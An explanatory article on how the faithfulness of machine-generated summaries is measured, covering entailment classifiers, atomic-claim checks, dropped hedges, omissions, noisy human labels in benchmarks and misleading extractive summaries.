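# Faithfulness of generated text beyond entailment checks

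## What faithfulness means and how entailment checks measure it

In research on text generation, faithfulness is how well a generated text conveys what its source conveys. The source is the document or set of facts that the text reports, such as the news article behind a summary, the radiology findings behind a letter to a patient, or the search results behind a chatbot's answer. Language models produce too much of this text for anyone to compare with its sources by hand, so researchers have built automatic tests. Most of these tests check whether the source entails each statement in the output, and researchers usually call a text faithful if it passes. But a text can pass and still sound more certain than its source or leave out the most important fact.

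### Faithful and true

A generated statement can be true but unfaithful to its source, or faithful but false. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss summaries of a BBC article about the Conservative Party's choice of Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London. One system wrote of the "2016" election. The election did take place in 2016, but the article never mentions the year, so the detail is true but unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues call such an addition an extrinsic hallucination. They call an error intrinsic when the model garbles material that is in the source, as when another system summarising the same article turned the Labour candidate, Sadiq Khan, into a former mayor.

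Annotators also found unsupported material in 76.9% of the human-written reference summaries in that dataset, which were opening sentences by BBC journalists. Most of this material was presumably true, and Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions that improve a summary. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a later survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), is stricter about tasks such as summarising and translating, where the input already holds everything the output needs. For these tasks it equates faithfulness with consistency with the input, and it reserves correctness about the world for open-ended tasks such as generating a news story.

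A faithful summary of a false document repeats the falsehood. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that silently depart from the documents they summarise, includes a grading prompt which warns that the document's central claim may be deliberately false. A summary is labelled "faithful" only if the claim appears with its "original meaning and epistemic strength intact", where epistemic strength is how firmly the text asserts the claim. If the document reports that a study "proved" something, a summary saying the study "found some evidence for" it fails. In *Trust but Verify* (2025), a survey of more than forty papers, Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer also define faithfulness more broadly than the tests in common use measure it. Under this definition, the source directly supports the summary, which neither adds, omits nor contradicts information.

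### How entailment became the standard test

One text entails another when the second must be true if the first is. Applied strictly, this rule would reject many harmless rewordings that rely on common knowledge, so researchers often use a looser one. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, by Cattan, Roit and colleagues, adopts a 2013 definition by Dagan and colleagues, under which a text entails a hypothesis if the text and some background knowledge together entail it, but the background knowledge alone does not. For example, a report that boiling water spilled on Max's hand entails that water hotter than 80 degrees Celsius spilled on it, because any reader knows roughly at what temperature water boils. The report does not entail that water boils at 100 degrees, because that is already background knowledge.

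Computational linguists had been training classifiers to detect entailment for years, a task called natural language inference. Such a classifier takes two texts and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction, or neutral. Neutral means that the first text neither establishes the second nor rules it out.

Maynez and colleagues applied one of these classifiers to one-sentence summaries that four systems wrote of 500 BBC articles. Annotators marked unsupported passages and found some in more than 70% of the summaries. The entailment score correlated with their faithfulness labels at 0.431, which is moderate but well above any other measure the study tried. The best version of ROUGE, the most popular measure at the time, reached only 0.197. ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a fluent fabrication on the right topic can score well. Maynez and colleagues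 also warned that a system could easily game the entailment score by copying a document's first sentence, which the document always entails.

Over the next few years, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recount, researchers trained classifiers on deliberately corrupted summaries (FactCC), compared texts sentence by sentence (SummaC), and pooled eleven datasets into a common benchmark (TRUE). Methods using entailment or question answering did best on TRUE.

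The split-and-verify form of the check took hold in 2023, when Min, Krishna and colleagues argued in *FActScore* that a sentence is too large a unit to grade. The sentences in ChatGPT's biographies of people held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported with unsupported ones. So they split each biography into atomic claims, short statements of a single fact each, compared every claim with Wikipedia and reported the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT. They designed the procedure for checking text against a trusted reference work, but it also works for checking a summary against its source document. It remains in use in *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version with the same two steps.

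*PrefixNLI* (2025) checks whole sentences instead of splitting them into atomic claims. It compares each sentence of a summary with the entire source, using a specialised checker called MiniCheck, and takes the proportion of entailed sentences as the faithfulness score. It also uses GPT-4.1 as a model judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade another model's output. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker, reports that splitting claims into atomic ones brings no consistent gain and costs two to four times as much.

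### The check, step by step

A split-and-verify check starts by giving a language model each sentence of the output, often with its neighbours for context, and having it list the atomic claims. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, split a sentence about Albert Einstein into one claim about his publishing special relativity in 1905 and another about his Nobel Prize in 1921. The Nobel claim begins with "He", so the pronoun has to be replaced before the claim can be checked alone. How far to split is partly a matter of taste. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, but that further splitting also produces "California exists".

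The check then compares each claim with a passage from the source, or with the whole source if it is short. According to Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, SummaC runs a classifier on every pairing of a source sentence with an output sentence, keeps the highest entailment score for each output sentence and averages the results. Min and colleagues retrieve passages from Wikipedia. How well the passage matches the claim matters a good deal. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims improved verdicts when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, and otherwise made little difference or did harm.

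The classifier then takes the passage and the claim and returns a score, the probability that the passage entails the claim. Cattan and colleagues ask a model judge to answer "Yes" or "No" and use the probability that the first word of its answer is "Yes". Steen and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, because they found that a high contradiction score is the more reliable sign of an unfaithful text.

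A claim counts as supported if its probability is at or above a threshold, which Cattan and colleagues set at 0.5 without tuning it to the data. Any other claim counts as unsupported, whether the source contradicts it or leaves it open.

The last step is a division:

faithfulness score = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims in the output

Min and colleagues say this formula assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. They chose biographies because these come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions.

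An invented case shows the arithmetic. The source reads: "In a survey of 400 adults, those who drank the tea slept 20 minutes longer on average. The researchers write that the tea may improve sleep." A model summarises: "A survey of 400 adults found that tea drinkers slept 20 minutes longer on average. The tea improves sleep." The splitter extracts four claims, and the classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, returns these (equally invented) results:

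| Claim | Probability of entailment | Verdict at 0.5 | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey covered 400 adults. | 0.98 | supported | supported |
| Tea drinkers slept longer. | 0.97 | supported | supported |
| The average difference was 20 minutes. | 0.95 | supported | supported |
| The tea improves sleep. | 0.64 | supported | not supported |

All four claims pass, so the summary scores 100%. It should score 75%, because the claim a reader would act on is unsupported. A threshold of 0.7 would give the correct score here but would wrongly reject more paraphrases elsewhere.

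How a text is split into claims can change its score just as much. Cattan and colleagues discuss a news report about a man who died in Swansea during a measles epidemic. A post-mortem examination had not established whether measles was the main cause of death, and an inquest had yet to open. In a model's one-sentence summary, the man "died of measles" and the inquest had already opened. FActScore's method splits this sentence into five claims, of which the source supports one, for a score of 20%. Cattan and colleagues prefer to split it into single relations between a verb and one of its participants ("Who died? A man"). This gives twelve claims, of which the source supports seven, for a score of 58%.

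### Errors missed in practice

The tea summary contains an error that entailment, properly applied, rules out. "X may cause Y" does not entail "X causes Y", because the first can be true while the second is false. "May" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, like "suggests" or "possibly". A perfect check would label the unhedged version neutral, count it as unsupported and lower the score. Li and colleagues reproduce a catalogue of errors that classes wrong modality (the degree of possibility or necessity that a sentence expresses) as an error of circumstance, along with wrong times and places.

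Some researchers treat certainty as separate from factual content. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measures what happens to certainty when models rewrite text, gives a hedged and an unhedged sentence about X causing Y and describes them as having the same semantic meaning. This is a reasonable way to isolate certainty for measurement, but it is logically mistaken. If specialists in hedging can treat "may" as separate from content, the designers of general-purpose checks probably will too.

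A working check can lose the hedge at almost every step, starting with the splitter, which can change the meaning of the text it splits. Metropolitansky and Larson tested four splitters and found that between 89.1% and 99.2% of the extracted claims followed from the text they came from. Their own splitter, Claimify, removes speculation by design because they consider it unverifiable. It discards a sentence about a technology that "could revolutionize transplantation" and cuts a clause about organisms that "may not survive much longer". This makes sense for checking facts against the web, but in a check on summaries, a model could add speculation with no basis in the source, and that speculation would never reach the classifier.

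Tran and colleagues check their splitter's output with rules that detect compound claims, near-duplicates, and missing names, dates or numbers. The rules don't detect a missing "may", so whether the word is kept depends on the model that does the splitting. Splitting also dilutes the effect of a single error on the score. A summary with thirty accurate background details and one claim stated with false certainty scores 97% even when the classifier judges every claim correctly.

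Matching a claim to individual source sentences can miss a hedge in the next sentence. Suppose the source reads, "Coffee lowers blood pressure. That, at least, is what the early data suggest." If the check keeps only the highest score across all source sentences, the claim that coffee lowers blood pressure matches the first sentence perfectly, and the second sentence, which qualifies it, doesn't affect the score.

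The score may be too high. "The tea may improve sleep" and "The tea improves sleep" share nearly every word, and language models are known to mistake shared words for entailment. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024) tested models on pairs such as "I was so happy that I cried" and "I was happy that I cried", where removing "so" changes what the sentence entails. The models were right on less than 10% of these pairs and leaned strongly towards "entailment". All scores above the threshold count the same, even inflated ones, so a claim at 0.64 counts as much as one at 0.98.

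Every check also has to tolerate paraphrase, since otherwise any rewording would count as an error. The prompt for a model judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes the line "Stylistic paraphrasing is acceptable; only factual content matters." It also requires direct support for every factual claim and a verdict of unfaithful in doubtful cases, so a strict judge might still catch a dropped hedge. But it doesn't specify whether a hedge such as "may" counts as style or content.

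Steen and colleagues trained the classifier to ignore phrases that hedge or establish rapport, because they observed that annotators often disregard them in dialogue. For example, annotators labelled one reply faithful even though it opens by professing a love of American pancakes, which the source does not support, before stating a fact from the source. Steen and colleagues added phrases that should not affect the verdict to training examples and left the labels unchanged. The classifier's results on dialogue improved markedly. The same training could make a classifier less sensitive to hedges that matter to the meaning.

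According to *UNCLE* (2025), none of the studies that score long answers by splitting them into parts and verifying each part examines whether the answers express uncertainty, or whether they express it accurately. These are faults in the evaluation methods, though, and the methods can improve. The best checker that Cattan and colleagues tried, GPT-4o, reached a balanced accuracy of only 76% to 82%.

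### Errors missed in principle

Other errors would remain however much entailment checks improved, because every statement in the text follows from the source. Such a text scores 100% by construction.

Another invented source reads: "Of the 200 patients in the trial, 120 improved. Nine developed liver failure, and the regulator stopped the trial early." A model summarises it as: "Most patients in the trial improved. The trial is now over." Both sentences of the summary follow from the source, but someone who reads only the summary will think the trial succeeded and ended as planned. This is partly because the summary omits the liver failures and partly because of an implicature, which is what a statement leads a reader to infer beyond its literal content. People who say only that a trial "is now over" normally mean that it finished as planned.

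The scoring formula does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures precision and not recall, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. Equal weighting makes this worse, because even a measure that counted omissions would penalize leaving out nine liver failures no more than leaving out the size of the trial. The first-sentence trick that worried Maynez and colleagues is the extreme case, since it produces a summary that passes an entailment check but may convey almost nothing of the document.

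Entailment checks also miss changes in order and tone. Moving the liver failures from the top of a long summary to the bottom changes none of its claims. Entailment doesn't distinguish "120 of the 200 patients improved" from "80 of the 200 patients failed to improve", though the two leave different impressions. Choosing words that make the same fact look better or worse is called framing. Some tone is lost before the check starts. Claimify, for example, removes "mind blowing" from a sentence about the speed of neutron stars because the phrase is subjective, and passes on only the figure.

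*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, draws on an observation by Chan and colleagues that soundness is a semantic property, concerning what follows from what, while misleadingness is pragmatic and concerns what readers infer. The survey accepts that this limits what logical methods can deliver, and adds that splitting a text into separate claims may preserve its truth without preserving its implicatures. For example, "The minister resigned after the audit" splits into the claims that the minister resigned, that there was an audit, and that the resignation came after it. None of these claims suggests that the audit led to the resignation, as the original sentence does. The gap between what follows logically and what readers infer is smaller for arithmetical claims. VeriFin, a system covered in the survey, uses a logic solver to check financial claims against filed data,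 and it accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims.

Removing certainty is also a faithfulness error. On the ordinary reading, "X causes Y" entails "X may cause Y", so a summary that weakens an established finding passes even a perfect entailment check. Checks also miss added certainty in practice, though a perfect one would catch it. A grader using the rubric from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* would object to both changes, because both alter the epistemic strength of the claim. Schemes based on the labels of natural language inference have no category for the weakened claim. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), for example, divides unfaithful sentences into contradicting and fabricated ones, after the labels "contradiction" and "neutral", and a sentence that the source entails is neither.

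The line between the two groups of errors is not always clear. Dagan allows for background knowledge, so some of a reader's inferences count as entailed. A generic is a generalisation with no stated quantity, such as "the drug helps patients", and it may or may not follow from "the drug helped 120 of 200 patients", depending on how one reads it. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. A better classifier will catch more dropped hedges, but it will not help with the trial summary. For that, someone has to check the source for what the summary leaves out, or compare what readers of each text come to believe.

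### Hedges without a source

Hedging also matters when a model answers from memory, with no document to be faithful to, because its wording may not match its own confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) compares decisiveness with intrinsic confidence. Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think a claim is, judging only by its wording, and intrinsic confidence is how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Faithful calibration is agreement between these two, while factual calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that always gives the same wrong birth date without hedging has good faithful calibration but poor factual calibration.

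## How entailment checks and human labels perform under test

Researchers usually test a faithfulness check by running it on texts that people have already labelled and counting how often the two verdicts match. The best checks now score about 80% on such tests, where guessing would score 50%. But hardly any of the tests measure separately whether a check catches a changed hedge or quantifier, and the human labels also contain errors.

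### Minimal pairs and hard cases

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses a test built from minimal pairs. Each pair is a summary of a news article and a copy in which an annotator has introduced one error, for example by changing "homegrown players" to "foreign players". Any difference between the two summaries' scores must therefore come from that error.

Ma and colleagues scored 889 pairs with twelve automatic measures and evaluated each measure in two ways. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the corrupted copy gets the lower score. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary outscores a randomly chosen unfaithful one, even if they come from different articles. BARTScore, a general measure of text quality, reached 91.9% consistency on the main set of pairs but an AUC of only 60.1%. SummaC, which uses an entailment classifier, had 68.4% consistency and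 an AUC of 55.9%. The highest AUC was 71.5%, for a method that generates questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the article.

AUC is more relevant in practice because a deployed check scores one summary at a time, without an error-free version for comparison, and so needs a threshold that works across articles. BARTScore usually gives the worse of two near-identical summaries a lower score, but its scores for good and bad summaries overlap too much for any threshold to separate them.

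*BUMP* has no error category for hedges. In the closest example, an annotator changed a summary to say that the footballer Jordan Henderson "is considering signing" a new contract, rather than that he "has signed" it. Eight of the twelve measures gave the altered version a lower score. When another annotator changed "urged" to "discouraged" in the same summary, all twelve gave it a lower score. This is some evidence that changes in commitment are harder to detect than reversals of meaning, but it is only one example, and the edit weakens the claim, whereas strengthening a claim is the more worrying error.

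Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from hard cases produced by newer models. They ran five detectors, a mix of trained classifiers and model judges, on summaries by ten language models, and kept the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed noisy passages, human annotators labelled the remaining 660 summaries. Bao and colleagues then scored twelve detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful texts a detector flags and the share of faithful texts it accepts. The scores ranged from 45% to 58%.

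The selection explains part of this. When five yes-or-no detectors split three to two, at least two of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on that summary can't exceed 60%. But detectors that played no part in the selection did little better. GPT-4-Turbo had the top score of 58%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50% and 55%. So these summaries were themselves hard to judge, but the scores are weak evidence of how detectors perform on ordinary ones, as Bao and colleagues warn.

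### Recent scores

Newer judges do better on less selective material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three model judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labelled claims from earlier faithfulness datasets. The judges reached balanced accuracies of 77.5% to 79.5% with access to the source and 56.5% to 58.7% without it. Access to the source therefore mattered far more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

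Kumar and colleagues also built a checker from a small entailment model, without a language model judge. On answers that stay close to retrieved passages, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, against 91.5% for a model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, its balanced accuracy was 52.2%, close to guessing. This is a serious weakness because many researchers use the method mainly on summaries.

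*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* shows a similar gap on 2,044 sentences from summaries, many of them written for *FaithBench* passages. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80.0%, and a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck reached 61.8%. Even GPT-5 caught only 68% of the unfaithful sentences, and it was wrong about 39% of the sentences it flagged. It also had an advantage, because the annotators had used it, among other models, to find possible mistakes in the labels it was later scored against.

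*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes an experiment in which model judges tracked factual errors less reliably than methods that split an answer into statements and classify each one. The experiment adds more and more errors to answers and measures how consistently each method's score falls as the errors increase. One of the splitting methods, which uses an open-weight language model to split the text and an entailment classifier to check it, had a correlation of -0.82 with the amount of error, where -1 would be perfect. Detecting many errors in one answer is easier than finding a single error in a good summary, which may be why a classifier can do well in this experiment but badly at finding single errors.

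### Hedges, quantifiers and tense

These scores don't show whether a check detects a change from "may improve" to "improves". Measuring that requires a test that changes only one such word. Few such tests exist, and the clearest, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers only model judges.

Chen and colleagues started from scientific sentences that claim exactly what their evidence supports and had a model exaggerate each one in a single respect. Three annotators compared the versions without knowing which was the original, and the researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it claimed more than the evidence supported. Seven model judges graded the sentences on a scale. The researchers converted the grades into verdicts, setting each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same under harmless edits such as reordering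 clauses. They then counted how often an exaggeration changed the verdict.

| Edit | Sentences | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier ("some" to "all") | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | 25 | 44.5% |
| Dropping the conditions of the observation | 33 | 37.9% |
| Changing tense or mood, so that one observation becomes a standing fact | 26 | 35.8% |
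| Widening the population | 34 | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" | 49 | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 48 | 21.0% |
| Harmless edits | 96 | 5.5% |

A valid judge would have changed its verdict every time in the first seven rows. When a hedge was removed, the judges kept the same verdict in about four out of five cases. All seven judges were better at detecting that a claim covered more cases than that it sounded more certain, though the difference was tiny for one of them.

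These numbers warrant some caution. The samples are small, and all seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so larger ones may do better. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of the exaggerations. A judge may also notice a change but not consider it large enough to alter the verdict. The paper's abstract reports how telling a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of exaggeration, but the body lists that experiment as not yet done.

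There seems to be no comparable test of entailment classifiers. Chen and colleagues argue that a measure of support is bound to miss exaggerations, because an exaggerated claim is still supported. They didn't test such a measure, and their argument is wrong if support means entailment, since a hedged claim does not entail the unhedged one. Much of the case against entailment checks depends on whether existing classifiers can detect a dropped hedge, which is still unknown. For now, the case is based mostly on how the checks work, plus this one study of judges.

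Most other controlled tests instead measure whether scores stay the same when edits preserve the meaning. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that MiniCheck's scores barely moved under such edits. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found MiniCheck highly sensitive to negations that preserve the meaning, and of the measures tested, only a ChatGPT judge reliably distinguished real corrections from harmless rewrites. Stable scores are useful, but they don't show that a check can detect changes in meaning, since a check that always returned the same score would also be stable.

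Model judges do sometimes catch errors that people overlook. *Averaging Bias* describes a summary that said a city "will provide" a parcel of land for housing, when the source reported only a recommendation to approve the terms. Another summary called a vote unanimous when it had passed because "the ayes have it". Human annotators had accepted both sentences, but all five model judges in the study flagged them. The researchers looked only at sentences that all five had flagged, so these cases can't show how often judges miss such errors.

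### Labels that forgive errors

Most benchmarks treat a summary as unfaithful if any of its sentences is unsupported, but many record only one human label for the whole summary. *Averaging Bias* examines whether annotators reject a summary for one unsupported sentence or accept it if it is mostly right.

The study had five open-weight models label every sentence in four benchmarks as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), then combined each text's labels by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, so a three-sentence summary with one error gets 0. The mean gives partial credit, so the same summary gets 0.67. If annotators apply the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean, provided the models label sentences accurately enough. Accuracy matters because one false alarm can turn the minimum from 1 to 0, while it lowers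 the mean only a little.

The mean correlated better than the minimum with the benchmark labels for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. On HaluEval, the largest model's labels correlated with the benchmark's at 0.47 using the mean and 0.39 using the minimum. The researchers also reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and found 61 to be unfaithful.

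The evidence that annotators average is weaker than it looks. HaluEval gives the clearest result, but its faithful examples are the dataset's original reference summaries and its unfaithful ones are deliberately corrupted versions. The labels therefore depend on where a summary came from and can't show how an annotator weighed its sentences. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) raises the broader concern of whether benchmark labels reflect what detectors are supposed to find. On AggreFact-Other, the other benchmark where all five models agreed, the sentence splitter produced so many fragments that the annotator marked 54% of the sampled units as unclear. The paper also says that the models' error rates are safely below the level at which its argument fails, but the confidence intervals in its own table cross that level for all five models on one benchmark and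 for some on AggreFact-Other.

A follow-up study avoids some of these problems by using two datasets in which people had labelled individual sentences. It split each sentence into atomic claims and had the same five models check them. The mean again correlated better in all ten comparisons. All five models flagged the same claim as unsupported in 13.9% of the sentences labelled faithful in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. The researchers reread ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed the error in four from the first and five from the second. If those small samples are typical, about one in twenty sentences labelled faithful contains an error that five fairly small models can find.

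Annotators may simply miss errors rather than choose to forgive them. They have more chances to notice an error in a summary with three than in a summary with one, so their labels would look like averages whether they missed errors or forgave them. In both cases, when a check flags an error that the annotators let through, the benchmark counts a correct verdict as a false alarm, and a more lenient check gets a better score. This is also relevant to the recent results, because AggreFact-Other is part of LLM-AggreFact, the collection on which Kumar and colleagues tested their judges. All five models found at least one unfaithful sentence in 40% of the AggreFact-Other summaries that people had labelled faithful.

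### Outside knowledge and double readings

Annotators can disagree without either being mistaken when they have different background knowledge. One article says that Jack Nicklaus won his first green jacket in 1963 and his sixth in 1986, and a model's summary of it says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will think the article supports the summary, but one who doesn't know this won't find the claim there.

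*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* gives such sentences a separate label, Out-Dependent, which applies when the source entails a sentence only in combination with outside knowledge. Knowledge of the language itself doesn't count as outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for the missing fact, so others can check the decision. About 8% of the sentences were labelled Out-Dependent, 76% faithful and 14% unfaithful.

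The label makes annotators' decisions more consistent, but it doesn't settle whether the addition is acceptable. It also fits poorly with the usual, looser definition of entailment, which counts common background knowledge as support. Someone still has to decide when a fact is too obvious to need a supporting web page. The model judges recognised few of the Out-Dependent sentences and mostly labelled them faithful. GPT-5's 80% score excludes these sentences and the ambiguous ones.

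Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, call a summary ambiguous when it has plausible readings that lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness. One example is a sentence in which Angela Merkel speaks after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". It could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, which the article doesn't support, or that she spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit, which the article does support.

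Their method is a debate between four copies of a language model. Two are assigned the position that the summary is faithful and two the position that it is unfaithful, regardless of what they would have said unprompted. They read each other's arguments and respond for up to three rounds, and may change their minds. If they still disagree, further copies of the model read the arguments and decide by majority vote. On summaries of council meetings, balanced accuracy rose from 68.2% for a single judge to 75.1%. Without the assigned positions the debate scored 69.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from making half the models argue for a verdict they might not have considered. The method also produced more false alarms.

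The arguments can also help detect ambiguity. If there are sound arguments on both sides, a model labels the sentence ambiguous. This method reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 52.0% for asking a judge the same question 41 times and looking for a near-even split. A judge can apparently give the same answer every time because it detects only one reading of the sentence.

Linguists working with Koupaee and colleagues found 131 ambiguous sentences among 770, or 17%. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* the share is under 1%. The two papers use different texts and define ambiguity differently. Koupaee and colleagues count unstated inferences as ambiguous, such as a summary in which parents "jumped in" to a pit when the source says only that they rescued their son from it. That looks more like an unsupported detail than a second reading. They also count statements that are correct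 but out of context.

Koupaee and colleagues recommend excluding ambiguous sentences before measuring faithfulness, and agreement between the judges and the human labels rose when they did so. This makes the comparison fairer, but a sentence that is accurate on one reading and misleading on another can still mislead some readers. If it is excluded, it might never count against the model that wrote it.

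### Disagreement between raters and measured accuracy

Bao and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among their annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.748 for clear cases. It fell to 0.679 when harmless additions counted as consistent with the source, and to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category. It was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, before annotators had discussed their differences.

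Errors in the labels limit what any check can score. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the check's own mistakes. A check with true accuracy *a* matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If the two labels are equally common, an alpha of 0.679 means that two raters agree on about 84% of items, as they would if each were wrong about 9% of the time. Scored against one such rater, a perfect check would get 91%, and a check that scored 80% would really be right about 86% of the time. Correcting for this noise would barely help the detectors in *FaithBench*, raising a measured accuracy of 58% to about 60%. But the noise also shrinks the measured differences between checks by nearly a fifth, which makes small leads, such as the 1.4 points that GPT-5 gained from access to relevant web pages, harder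 to trust.

The calculation also assumes that every item has a right answer. An ambiguous sentence may not have one, and a check is marked wrong if its label is based on a different reading from the annotator's.

The assumption that annotators and the check make errors independently is the more dangerous one. If both overlook a dropped hedge, the benchmark counts the check's verdict as correct and overstates its accuracy. Higher agreement among annotators wouldn't help if they all overlooked it. This could easily happen, since Steen and colleagues observed that annotators of dialogue often disregard hedging phrases. But people can recognise the error when asked about it. Chen and colleagues showed annotators the two versions side by side and asked whether either claimed too much, and a majority identified the exaggerated version in 48 of 58 hedge removals.

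## Summaries copied word for word that still mislead

An extractive summary consists only of sentences or clauses copied from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content in new words. Copying does not guarantee faithfulness, even though a sentence always entails itself and earlier studies had found that summaries that copy more are more faithful. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 extractive summaries of news articles and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. The systems they tested are now mainly of historical interest, but the study is still the clearest early demonstration that a text can mislead even when its source supports every sentence.

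Researchers already knew about parts of the problem, such as pronouns losing their referents when a program lifts a sentence out of context. But they usually treated this as poor readability, and nobody had counted how often it changed what a summary conveyed.

### Five types of error

The main example is a CNN article about rubbish on Mount Everest. It opens by saying that most climbers who try to reach the summit fail. "But they do leave their trash", it continues, thousands of pounds of it, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to bring down at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. Further down, it mentions that more than 200 climbers have died attempting the peak and that other people have tried to clean up the trash before.

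In an incorrect coreference, a word such as "they" or "that" refers to one thing in the source and another in the summary. For example, one system summarized an article about an army team going up Everest because of the trash there. It copied the opening sentence, which says that most climbers fail to reach the top, and a later "that's why" sentence about the team, but left out the text about trash in between. The summary therefore says the team is going up because most climbers fail to reach the top.

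Incomplete coreference occurs when a summary copies a pronoun or similar expression without making clear what it refers to. One summary begins with "that's why" but leaves out the reason.

In an incorrect discourse, a connecting word or a fragment attaches to the wrong neighbouring text. Systems that copy clauses rather than whole sentences are prone to this. One of them put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which wrongly implies that the climbers died cleaning it up.

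In an incomplete discourse, a connecting word or fragment appears without the text it depends on. For example, one summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" and leaves out what the "but" contrasts with.

The fifth type, other misleading information, covers any other selection that leaves a wrong impression or a very different sentiment. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a report on a steak-eating contest in which teams of football players and professional wrestlers lost to a 124-pound mother of four. The summary copies a sentence introducing the men, another saying the contest "wasn't even close", and a third about more than 13 pounds of steak. It leaves out the woman, so the men seem to have won.

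Zhang and colleagues class incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse as not entailed, because the source doesn't support what the summary says. They treat the other three types as entailed. For example, if the source says that Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple, they count "He eats an apple" as entailed, though a reader may take "he" to be Jack.

Some of the paper's examples don't fit this division. One article reports that early news stories called a Texas family's daughters the first all-female quintuplets born in the US, then corrects this because another set had been born in 1959. A clause-copying system kept only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". The paper classifies this as incomplete discourse, and therefore as entailed, but the source contradicts it. The steak summary has the opposite problem, because it misleads partly through faults of discourse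 and reference. It contains "On one side" without the other side, and "That's more than 13 pounds" without the meal that "that" refers to.

### What the annotators found

Zhang and colleagues took 100 random articles from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories and summarised each with 16 systems. Two of the researchers and two computer science undergraduates labelled the summaries over about three months. Two annotators read each summary independently, then discussed and resolved any disagreements about coreference and discourse. For misleading information, which is more subjective, an annotator who had seen no problem looked again with the partner's answer in view but was free to disagree. A summary counted as misleading only if both annotators said it was.

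| Type of error | Classed as entailed? | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | no | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | yes | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | no | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | yes | 171 (10.7%) |
| Other misleading information | yes | 79 (4.9%) |
| At least one of these | | 484 (30.3%) |

Under this classification, at most 81 summaries (5%) fail entailment. An earlier study put the figure at about 30% for abstractive summaries from the same collection, so copying prevents most false statements. But if the classification is right, even a perfect entailment check would miss 86% of the problems in the table.

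The 4.9% figure is the most interesting because it covers summaries that misled in ways the annotators could not attribute to coreference or discourse. It is also the least certain. At least one annotator called 149 summaries misleading, but the other still disagreed about 70 of them after seeing the first one's answer. Counting all 149 would raise the share to 9.3%.

The 30.3% depends on which systems were included. Two of the 16 were "oracles", which pick the sentences or clauses that overlap most with a human-written reference summary. A usable system couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the reference in advance. The two oracles had the highest ROUGE scores and the most errors, 167 of the 578 problems in the table. They often copy from the middle of an article, where sentences depend more on what came before. Without them, the average falls from 0.36 problems per summary to 0.29.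 The system with the fewest problems, five in 100 summaries, copies the first three sentences of the article, so its text stays connected.

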